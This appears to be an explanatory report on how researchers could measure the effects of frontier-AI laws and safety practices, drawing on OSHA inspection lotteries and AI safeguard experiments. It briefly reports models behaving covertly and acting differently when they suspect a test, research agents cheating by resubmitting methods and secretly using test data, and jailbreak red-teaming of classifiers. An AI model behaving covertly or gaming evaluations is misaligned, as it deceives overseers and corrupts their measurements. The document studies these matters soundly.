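Researchers could instead compare models from the same company. California's framework requirement covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so a developer might release one model above that threshold and another just below it. Researchers would then compare whether the developer tested each model for dangerous capabilities and had outsiders check the results. Both models come from people with the same intentions, which removes the main selection effect. But the same staff would probably test both models in the same way. If the researchers found no difference, the law might have had no effect, or it might have improved the tests for both.

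### Staying below the line

Regression discontinuity fails if companies can choose their side of the threshold. A developer could stay below the compute threshold by stopping training at 9 × 10^25 calculations, but not by training in stages, because the law also counts fine-tuning and later modifications. A company that expects to earn $510 million could stay below the revenue threshold by postponing a contract until January.

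The companies most likely to stay just below a legal threshold are those that least want the duties it triggers. Suppose there are four companies near the threshold on each side, two careful and two hurried. Careful companies have 20 failures per 100 releases, and hurried ones have 50. If the two hurried companies above the threshold move below it, the two careful companies left above it average 20 failures, while the six below average (2 × 20 + 4 × 50) / 6 = 40. The law seems to prevent 20 failures per 100 releases, although it has only moved two companies below the threshold.

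The leading developers are unlikely to give up a more capable model or millions in revenue to avoid publishing a document, especially one that most of them have already published. Smaller companies, which this design depends on, are more likely to do so.

Researchers normally look for avoidance by checking whether cases cluster on one side of the threshold. It would be suspicious if eight models were trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 calculations and only one with slightly more. But many developers don't publish these figures, and an outside estimate that is wrong by a factor of two could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

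Lawmakers can also change the threshold. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), New York's law originally applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the legislature, following California, replaced a definition of large developers based on computing with one based on revenue. A start-up that spends $300 million on training but earns little could therefore have had the full duties under the old version but only the lighter ones under the new.

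This change might itself be a natural experiment. If such start-ups had begun writing frameworks after the first version passed in June 2025, researchers could check whether the start-ups stopped when the governor signed the amendment in March 2026. They could compare them with start-ups that neither version covered. Companies that carried on probably had their own reasons for wanting a framework. Researchers would need internal drafts to see who stopped, because abandoned frameworks would not appear in public records.

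### Before and after the start date

Researchers could also compare the same companies before and after a law takes effect. For California, they could measure the share of new models that developers release with a summary of their risk assessments and any outside testing, and compare it with the same companies' share before January 2026. A company's lasting intentions would affect both shares equally.

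However, companies rarely wait for a law's start date. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, three months before it took effect, and Zhu dates the first version of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for its legal duties, to December 2025. Companies have had longer to prepare for New York's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the governor's original signature to 19 December 2025, more than a year before the law's start date. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so developers have almost 18 months from then before they need a framework there.

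Suppose 50% of new models came with a risk summary in the year before California's legislature took up the bill, 70% in the last months of 2025, and 75% in 2026. Comparing 2026 with the months just before gives an effect of 5 percentage points, which is an underestimate if companies had already begun to comply. Comparing 2026 with the earlier year gives 25 points, but this includes the effects of everything else that changed in between, such as more capable models and pressure from customers. In the second half of 2026, it would also include companies' response to the attack on Hugging Face.

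Doubts about the state laws could instead delay companies' response. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order from December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A company that expected the courts to strike down a law, or Congress to override it, might not change its practices until well after the official date.

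A group of unaffected companies would help to separate the law's effects from everything else, as in difference in differences. American economists who study state laws often find such a group in a neighboring state. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts how a 2026 Utah bill with the same thresholds as California's died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. Utah still can't serve as the comparison group, because the same companies sell the same models in both states. Anthropic, for example, doesn't have a separate framework for Utah. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three state laws have in effect created a national standard. This benefits people in Utah but makes the laws' effects harder to measure.

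### What the official records will contain

Incident reports to the state are a poor outcome measure. California had no such reports before 2026, so there is nothing to compare them with. The state also keeps individual reports confidential. It will publish anonymised totals from January 2027, with New York following a year later and Illinois by January 2029. Because the totals won't identify companies, outsiders won't be able to tell whether incidents fell at those that had no framework before.

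The laws also define a critical safety incident narrowly. It generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the laws define as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even without such harm, an incident counts if a model deceives its developer to evade control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Most of the break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 would probably not count, so a law could prevent many such break-ins without changing the official totals.

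Changes to the frameworks are easier to observe. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change. Zhu compared successive versions of companies' frameworks with their announcements to measure how well they explained such changes. The announcements did not fully identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% at all. If the law improves disclosure, these shares should fall for revisions made after January 2026.

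Most of the improvement would have to come from companies like xAI, which didn't explain any of its four revisions in Zhu's data. Anthropic had already been voluntarily publishing a marked-up copy with every new version of its RSP since version 2.2. The law requires a reason for the change but not a list of what changed, so a company could comply with a paragraph about "evolving best practice" and leave readers to find the deleted promises themselves. The data also include only 19 revisions by seven companies, counting those from before the law.

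### The missing laggards

The most direct way to study a framework requirement is to compare companies that published a framework only because of the law with companies that already had one. If outside testers had attacked both groups' models before and after the deadline, and the first group's safeguards had improved more, the difference in improvement would estimate what compulsory frameworks add.

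California's law may not have led any new companies to publish frameworks so far. In September 2026, more than eight months after the law took effect, Zhu's collection still included frameworks from twelve companies. Zhu looked for companies' main policies on catastrophic risk, so the collection might have left out a document that a thirteenth company wrote only for California. But if the law had forced several laggards to publish, some of them would probably have appeared in the collection.

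Lawmakers knew that most of the companies they had in mind had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The California legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. New York's legislature made the same finding in almost the same words. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky observes that regulation can much more easily require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. He thinks that having a policy like the RSP is a substantial part of what the most promising AI laws require, and that no law has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

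When a law copies existing practice, lawmakers know that companies can comply, and the law prevents companies from abandoning the practice later. But it barely changes what the always-adopters do. Suppose a law requires ten companies to have a safety framework and nine already have one. If writing one prevents 10 failures per 100 releases at the tenth company, the average across all ten falls by only 1 failure per 100 releases. A study of the whole group could easily miss so small a change.

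Using the law as an instrumental variable would correct for the dilution only if the law had no effect on the other nine companies. If the threat of fines prevented just 0.5 failures per 100 releases at each of them, the estimate for the framework would rise from 10 to 14.5.

Fines might also make the leading companies promise less, because a developer that could be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to leave ambitious promises out of it. GovAI notes that Anthropic meets its legal obligations with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the RSP. The separation may be only for administrative convenience. But researchers should compare the two documents over time, because a law that led nine companies to replace ambitious voluntary policies with weaker legal ones could do harm even if it improved a tenth company.

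The law may not cover all of the most obvious laggards. Alibaba Cloud still had no published framework in July 2026. Its parent company has far more than $500 million in revenue, so California's duty applies to Alibaba Cloud if it has trained a large enough model, but outsiders may not know whether it has. From 2027, New York's public list will help show which developers are covered, because large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A developer not on the list could be below the thresholds, absent from New York or breaking the law.

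### Choosing how to comply

Companies also make choices under mandatory rules. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but doesn't set the thresholds. A hurried company can therefore write a framework that commits it to little, just as it could when frameworks were voluntary. Anyone who counts published frameworks will record the company as fully compliant even if its practices haven't changed.

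Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. Companies that refuse to sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Because the Act binds both groups, comparing them measures the effect of the code rather than the effect of the Act.

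*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that most of the major technology companies endorsed the code and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Each company chose how much of the code to accept, and its reasons might also affect how safely it behaves.

These choices do not closely match how careful the companies seem. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, the four companies that had signed the whole code (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral) averaged 1.82, 0.5 more than Meta, but Mistral came last of all nine companies. Part of the gap exists because the index gives credit for signing.

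A company might refuse to sign the code for reasons unrelated to safety. Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and a company with many copyright disputes might object to the copyright chapter even if it cares a lot about preventing bioweapons. If most refusals had reasons like these, signing would be closer to a natural experiment than it looks. But Meta was the only leading Western developer to refuse outright, so it would be the entire comparison group, and nobody could separate the effect of refusing from the other ways Meta differs from the signatories.

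xAI's partial signature allows a slightly better comparison. If the code changes conduct, xAI should improve more on the safety measures it accepted than on the transparency measures it rejected, relative to companies that signed both. This removes xAI's general attitude from the estimate. It doesn't remove the possibility that xAI accepted the safety chapter because it already planned to do those things.

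### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to estimate how any of the four laws has affected companies' safety practices or the number of failures. *Studying AI Act Mentions*, from November 2026, takes a first look at the European law's impact on Hugging Face by studying mentions of the Act. A developer who mentions the Act has at least heard of it, but might have documented the model just as well without the law.

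Comparisons between regions can mislead readers about a law's effects. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on transparency. The 18 American models averaged 28.4, while the 16 European and 5 Chinese ones averaged 25.6. This gap doesn't show that the AI Act has failed to make European developers more open. The comparison groups models by where their developers come from, but the Act covers any general-purpose model that a company offers in the European Union, so all three groups may have the same duties.

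The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there are few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are new and partly because public information is scarce and standard external audits are lacking. Illinois's SB 315 may supply such audits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that it is the first American law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and that the auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents.

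The Illinois audit requirement gives researchers a better chance of measuring an effect than the other duties because it goes beyond what most companies already do. Anthropic has an outside party review its main procedural commitments each year, but the Illinois audit must also assess a company's internal controls in detail. Audits could therefore change conduct even at companies that would have adopted safety practices without the law. Developers that grow past $500 million later will need their first audit 90 days after they qualify, so they could serve as a comparison group until then, though rapid growth changes a company in many other ways.

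Companies will probably fix some problems before the first auditor arrives, and a study that starts in January 2028 would miss those improvements. To measure them, someone would have to examine the same controls in 2027, with the companies' permission. Even then, the study would have no comparison group of established developers, because the law requires all of them to be audited in the same year. Choosing at random which developers to audit first would have left some for comparison.

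## Randomised experiments: workplace inspections and AI safety techniques

If a regulator draws lots to decide which developers to audit first, careful companies are no more likely than hurried ones to be audited early. Researchers therefore trust randomised experiments more than comparisons between volunteers and everyone else. The best randomised evidence on a practice like an outside audit comes from American workplaces, where safety inspectors have sometimes chosen whom to visit by lottery. AI companies have run many experiments on techniques such as filters and training methods, but no published experiment appears to have randomised an organisational practice at such a company.

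### How a lottery removes the selection effect

The selection effect in the invented industry arose because careful companies were a larger share of adopters than of non-adopters. If a coin toss decided which companies adopted the practice, careful companies would on average be the same share of both groups, and the selection effect would average zero. The coin toss would also balance, on average, wealth, talent and anything else that affects safety, including things nobody has thought to measure, which matching and regression can't adjust for.

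But random assignment balances the two groups only on average. With thousands of companies the groups will be nearly identical, but with only ten, four of the five careful companies could easily end up in the same group.

Selection effects can also return if companies ignore the result of the lottery. Suppose it assigns 100 companies out of 200 to an audit that does nothing. Half of each group is careful, with 20 failures per 100 releases, and half is hurried, with 50, so both groups average 35. All 50 careful companies assigned to the audit accept it, but only 20 of the hurried ones do. The 70 audited companies average (50 × 20 + 20 × 50) / 70, or about 29 failures. Compared with the 100 companies not assigned to the audit, they have about 6 fewer failures per 100 releases, but only because careful companies were more likely to comply.

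To avoid this, researchers compare all the companies assigned to the audit with all those not assigned to it, regardless of what the companies then did. This is called *intention-to-treat* analysis, and here it correctly gives an effect of 35 − 35 = 0. When a practice does work, the method understates its effect on the companies that adopt it, because the assigned group includes companies that refused. Researchers can correct for this by using the lottery as an instrumental variable. They divide the effect of assignment by how much assignment raised the share of companies audited. A lottery is an unusually good instrument because it is unlikely to affect safety except by leading to an audit.

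### Random inspections in California

Regulators usually send inspectors to places with recent accidents or complaints. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to be more dangerous than others, which makes inspections look harmful. But injury rates tend to fall after a sudden rise even without an inspection, which makes inspections look helpful. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that matching and regression can give highly inaccurate results in this situation.

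Between 1996 and 2006, California's regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces and injury costs fell by 26%. Both results were statistically significant, but the 95% confidence intervals included reductions as small as about 2% in injuries and 8% in costs.

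Levine presented the study to Congress a month later. Levine (2012) reported that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years and that inspections did no detectable harm to business. Employment was 2.7% higher at inspected firms. That difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval ruled out a fall in employment of more than about 0.5%. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others.

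The researchers had to check that injuries had fallen, not just the number that employers recorded. Most earlier studies had used the injury logs that employers must keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and demand better ones, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, after the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Levine and his co-authors therefore counted claims on workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees' medical bills and part of their wages. Inspections don't change employers' incentives to record these claims. The total cost of claims fell by more than their number, whereas we would expect the opposite if inspected employers had merely discouraged claims for minor injuries.

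The study was not quite a randomised experiment, however. According to a review by CLEAR, a US Labor Department project that grades such evidence, the researchers did not know exactly which workplaces had been in the lottery, so they built the comparison group from uninspected firms of similar size in the same industry and region. Some of those firms might have won the lottery and never received a visit. CLEAR therefore classes the study as non-experimental and rates its evidence as moderate, although injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections. The lottery still removed the most serious bias, since inspectors did not choose these workplaces because of a recent accident.

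Levine contrasted these inspections with a voluntary federal programme whose members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages. A workplace must have a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in, so members would have good records even if the programme did nothing. Comparing changes over time doesn't solve the problem. If 100 firms with average injury rates adopted the programme's methods and the methods had no effect, some firms would still have fewer injuries two years later by luck. Only those firms could join, so the members would show a clear improvement since adopting the methods. An AI safety label that required a clean record would be misleading in the same way.

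### The larger federal trial

The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), ran a bigger lottery. Every year it listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates in dangerous industries and sent each area office its part of the list. An office with too few inspectors to visit them all entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used the lists from 2001 to 2010, and this time they knew which workplaces had been in the lottery.

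The effect was smaller than in California. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the research, reports that among 13,251 workplaces, being chosen for inspection reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3% over four years. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The published analysis followed the workplaces for five years and found a reduction of about 3.5%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, which just meets the usual 5% standard for significance. The two estimates are almost the same, so it would be a mistake to treat them as conflicting results.

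The effect of an inspection itself is harder to estimate. Johnson and colleagues show that after four years, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others, because a workplace not chosen one year could be chosen in another. The lottery therefore raised the share inspected by only 50 percentage points, and dividing the 3.5% reduction by 0.5 gives 7% per inspection. The researchers estimate 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years. Arnold Ventures gives 4%, which it calls conservative because the figure doesn't adjust for inspections in the comparison group.

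This trial relied on injuries that employers reported to OSHA, so the researchers focused on serious injuries, which are harder to leave out, and repeated the analysis without any workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor records. The estimated reduction rose slightly, to about 4%. This suggests that better record-keeping after inspections had made the reduction look only a little smaller than it was. The repeated analysis can't rule out that some employers learned to conceal injuries and were never caught.

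*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) states that the two studies together show widespread benefits from inspections. The direction of the results supports this claim, but the quoted figures, 9.4% for California and 9% for the federal programme, make the results look more similar than they are. The federal figure depends on how one adjusts for inspections in the comparison group, and being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by only 3–4%.

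In a separate federal trial, *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned 2,520 worksites to a warning letter, a letter and an inspection, or neither. The group assigned to both had 7.4% fewer injuries and similar incidents than its comparison group, but the confidence interval ran from a 25% reduction to a 10% increase. Despite the random assignment, the result was too imprecise to show whether the letter and inspection reduced injuries.

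OSHA had cancelled the survey that was supposed to measure the results, so the evaluators had to use records collected at follow-up inspections, and many of those inspections never took place. Injury rates were missing for 71% of the comparison group and 47% of the group assigned to inspection, so the worksites with data in the two groups may no longer have been comparable. OSHA also mistakenly named most of the comparison worksites in its online list of worksites that had received a warning letter. Missing data could also cause a trial of audits at AI companies to fail. If the auditors were the main source of data on failures, there would be little data on the companies without an audit.

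### Testing an AI model with and without a safeguard

Engineers can run the same AI model with and without a safeguard, so they can observe both potential outcomes. The company's intentions are the same in both cases, so there is no selection effect. Models' answers vary by chance and attackers differ in skill, so researchers still need many attempts to get a reliable result.

The first version of Anthropic's classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked the user's messages and the model's answers separately. Anthropic reported that out of 10,000 machine-written attacks, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers. But the classifiers also increased computing costs by about 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

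In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an improved design that judges each answer in the context of the conversation. They paid people to seek detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Attackers found 13 serious attacks in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate.

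This comparison is weaker than it looks. If the two designs were equally strong and serious attacks were independent, there would still be about a 25% chance that two or fewer of the 15 serious attacks would be against the new design. The designs also protected different models, the old classifiers Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the new ones Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because the system's strength depends mainly on the classifiers. A better test would use the same model for both designs and randomly assign attackers to each.

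The evidence is better on disruption to ordinary use and on computing needs. The final version flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computing power needed by the design tested with the 226,000 queries. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

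Other experiments change the model itself. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained models to consider rules against covert behaviour before acting. Covert behaviour includes secretly breaking a rule or withholding information that matters to the task. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, OpenAI's o3 behaved covertly 13% of the time before training and 0.4% afterwards. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

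Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran such experiments on a much larger scale by having AI agents do the research. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, each in a small model. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, see the model's scores on several safety tests and try again. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

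Trying so many methods creates its own selection problem. If 150 useless methods each get a score with a random error of about 2 points, the best of them will seem to improve the model by about 5 points. Chen and colleagues therefore used a further test that the agents never saw. For all ten behaviours, the method with the best score on the visible tests also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced nearly all of the behaviours in simulated conversations that were not used to choose the methods.

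The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted ideas. This comparison is much less fair than the one between trained and untrained models, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers who ran the experiment acknowledge this, and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

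Some agents also cheated, for example by resubmitting the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, or by secretly using data from the tests. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded them. People who run safety experiments have similar temptations, and nobody reviews all their code.

### From a technique to a policy

These experiments show that a technique changed the models under test, but not that a policy led the company to use it. Nor do they show that AI development as a whole became safer, because an experiment on a single model holds constant whether users switch to other models and which models the company releases. If 100 people seek help with a weapon from one company's model and a new filter stops 90 of them, but 60 of those 90 then get the same help from a rival's unfiltered model, the filter has stopped only 30. A better filter could even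 increase the total risk if it made a company willing to release a much more dangerous model.

Companies also choose which experiments to run and which results to publish. A company that tests ten useless safeguards at the usual 5% significance level has about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to work, and it can choose to publish only that result. All of Cunningham's co-authors work at Anthropic, and two of the three researchers who ran the study of automated agents have ties to the company. This is no reason to think that they hid anything, but readers can't tell how many disappointing results a company has left unpublished.

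The inspection researchers dealt with this by posting their analysis plan online, and they chose their statistical method without knowing which workplaces the lottery had picked. They later revised the plan, partly to follow workplaces for longer, but both versions are public, so readers can see the changes. AI companies could similarly register a test of a safeguard before running it. Chen and colleagues did something like this in their study. They made each agent write up its method before it saw a result, then froze the text.

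### Why nine companies are too few

A regulator could test an organisational practice directly by assigning it to companies at random. For example, a lottery among the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index could assign four to a yearly outside audit and leave the other five alone. There are (9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 126 ways to choose the four.

Researchers could then ask how surprising the result would be if the audit did nothing. In that case, each company would have had the same number of failures in either group, so researchers could calculate the gap between the groups for each of the 126 draws. The one-sided p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the real one. Its minimum is 1/126, or about 0.8%, which it reaches only if the four audited companies have the four best records.

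Suppose a trial audits four companies chosen at random from nine in the invented industry, of which five are careful and four hurried. The audit prevents 5 failures per 100 releases at a careful company and 15 at a hurried one, an average of about 9. The result is significant at the 5% level in only 45 of the 126 possible draws, or 36%. In 5 of these 45 draws, all four audited companies are careful, and the audit seems to prevent 29 failures per 100 releases. In the other 40, three are careful, and it seems to prevent 18. The trial therefore detects the benefit only when chance puts most of the careful companies in the audited group, and it then overstates the benefit by a factor of two or three.

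Pairing similar companies and tossing a coin within each pair would prevent such lopsided draws. But nine companies make only four pairs, and four coin tosses have only 16 possible outcomes. The smallest possible p-value would be 1/16, or about 6%, so even a perfect result would miss the 5% standard.

### Dates, releases and teams

A regulator could instead audit all nine companies and use the lottery to set the dates. If one company started each month, there would be 362,880 possible orders, and researchers could compare each company with its own past as well as with those still waiting. Every company would eventually be audited, which makes the design easier to defend. But the results would come from only nine companies, and after the last one started there would be no unaudited company left for comparison. Companies that knew their dates would prepare in advance, so the waiting group would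 improve too.

The threat of an OSHA inspection alone seems to have had no effect on later injuries. Workplaces with injury rates just high enough to get onto OSHA's main list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below the cut-off. Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces on either side of the cut-off that the lottery had not picked for inspection, and found no difference in later injuries. However, OSHA didn't tell employers that they were on the list until an inspector arrived, whereas an AI company would probably know that an audit was coming.

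Model releases outnumber companies. If a company makes 20 releases and updates in a year, a lottery could assign 10 of them to a review by outside experts, on top of the usual tests. Outside attackers who didn't know which models had been reviewed would then measure how hard it was to get past each one's safeguards. But models from the same company share a lot of code and training data, so a flaw found in one review would probably be fixed in every later release, including the comparison releases. The trial would then understate the review's effect.

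Internal teams are the most practical units to randomise, because a large developer has dozens of them. A trial could involve 40 teams that set up the environments in which the company trains or tests its models. A lottery would give 20 of them a reviewer from elsewhere in the company, who would have to approve every new environment before anyone used it. For six months, a separate group would plant ten harmless flaws in each team's work, such as an internet connection that should be closed, though it leads only to a dummy server. The outcome would be the share of flaws that people catch before a model runs in the environment. Configuration errors of this kind caused several of the break-ins in 2026, so this outcome would measure safety more directly than a count of completed forms.

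Such a trial could detect a realistic effect. If teams without a reviewer catch 50% of the planted flaws and teams with one catch 70%, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 points if every flaw were independent, and perhaps 7 allowing for some teams being more careful than others. Researchers should count every team in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if its manager avoided the reviewer. Planting flaws would also avoid the problem that ruined the trial by Peto and colleagues, because the company would collect the same data on all 40 teams.

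Judging by the workplace inspections, spillover would be a bigger problem between teams in one company than between companies. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) used the federal lottery to study workplaces that had not been inspected. An inspection reduced the rate of serious injuries at the same firm's other sites by 2.2% over the next four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same region. The researchers detected no effect on other firms nearby. AI engineers in one company share tools and eat lunch together, so a reviewer's advice to one team would probably reach the comparison teams.

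A company could measure whether reviewers' advice spreads to other teams by giving reviewers to a quarter of the teams in some divisions and three quarters in others, again by lottery. If teams without a reviewer caught more flaws in the divisions with more reviewers, the advice was spreading. The OSHA data showed no spillover between firms, but that is less reassuring for AI, where a few leading companies hire one another's staff.

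### Consent and the people at risk

OSHA did not need employers' consent for its lottery. It could legally inspect any workplace on its lists but had too few inspectors to visit them all, so drawing lots was a fair way to choose. AI companies would have to agree to most trials, so selection would still affect the results. A lottery removes the differences between the groups inside a trial, but not those between companies that take part and companies that refuse. If only careful developers agreed to test reviewers, the result would describe only the always-adopters. A law could solve this by requiring audits and setting their dates by lottery, which Illinois's law does not do.

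The public would also bear some of the risk without having consented. It would be wrong to switch off the bioweapons filter on a dangerous model for a random half of its users to test the filter's effect. A trial should therefore only add a safeguard to those that a company already considers necessary, and should stop if the extra safeguard proves clearly better or a serious danger appears. Withholding an extra audit for a few months is easier to justify, especially when there aren't enough auditors and nobody knows whether the audits work. Employees should also know that the company plants flaws in their work, though not where, and managers should not use the results to punish individuals.

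### A lottery for outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These pledges offer a chance to test this practice at two of the most important developers. But a lottery that decided only which company went first would have two possible outcomes, so the p-value could not be lower than 1/2.

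The lottery would have to take place inside the companies. Each could divide its work into 12 areas, such as the training tasks for coding agents or the tests run by a particular supplier. The evaluators would cover six randomly chosen areas in the first six months and the rest afterwards. There are 924 ways to choose six areas out of 12, so the two companies' draws have 924 × 924 = 853,776 possible combined outcomes. A small team of evaluators could hardly cover everything at once anyway, so the lottery need not delay their work.

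Some areas should be left out of the lottery. If a company has just lost control of an agent during a security test, the evaluators should start there. They should also be free to follow a problem into an area that the lottery has not yet reached, because a warning should not be ignored to protect the experiment. Researchers would still analyse that area according to its lottery assignment, which would make the evaluators' effect look smaller but would not reintroduce the selection effect.

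The number of problems the evaluators report would be a poor measure of success because of detection bias. It would be better to test all 24 areas with planted flaws and with attacks by testers who don't know where the evaluators have worked. The companies would need to agree on these measures before the draw and let someone else publish the results. They would also need to hold the draw before the evaluators settle into the areas whose managers most want them, because that would bring back the selection effect.
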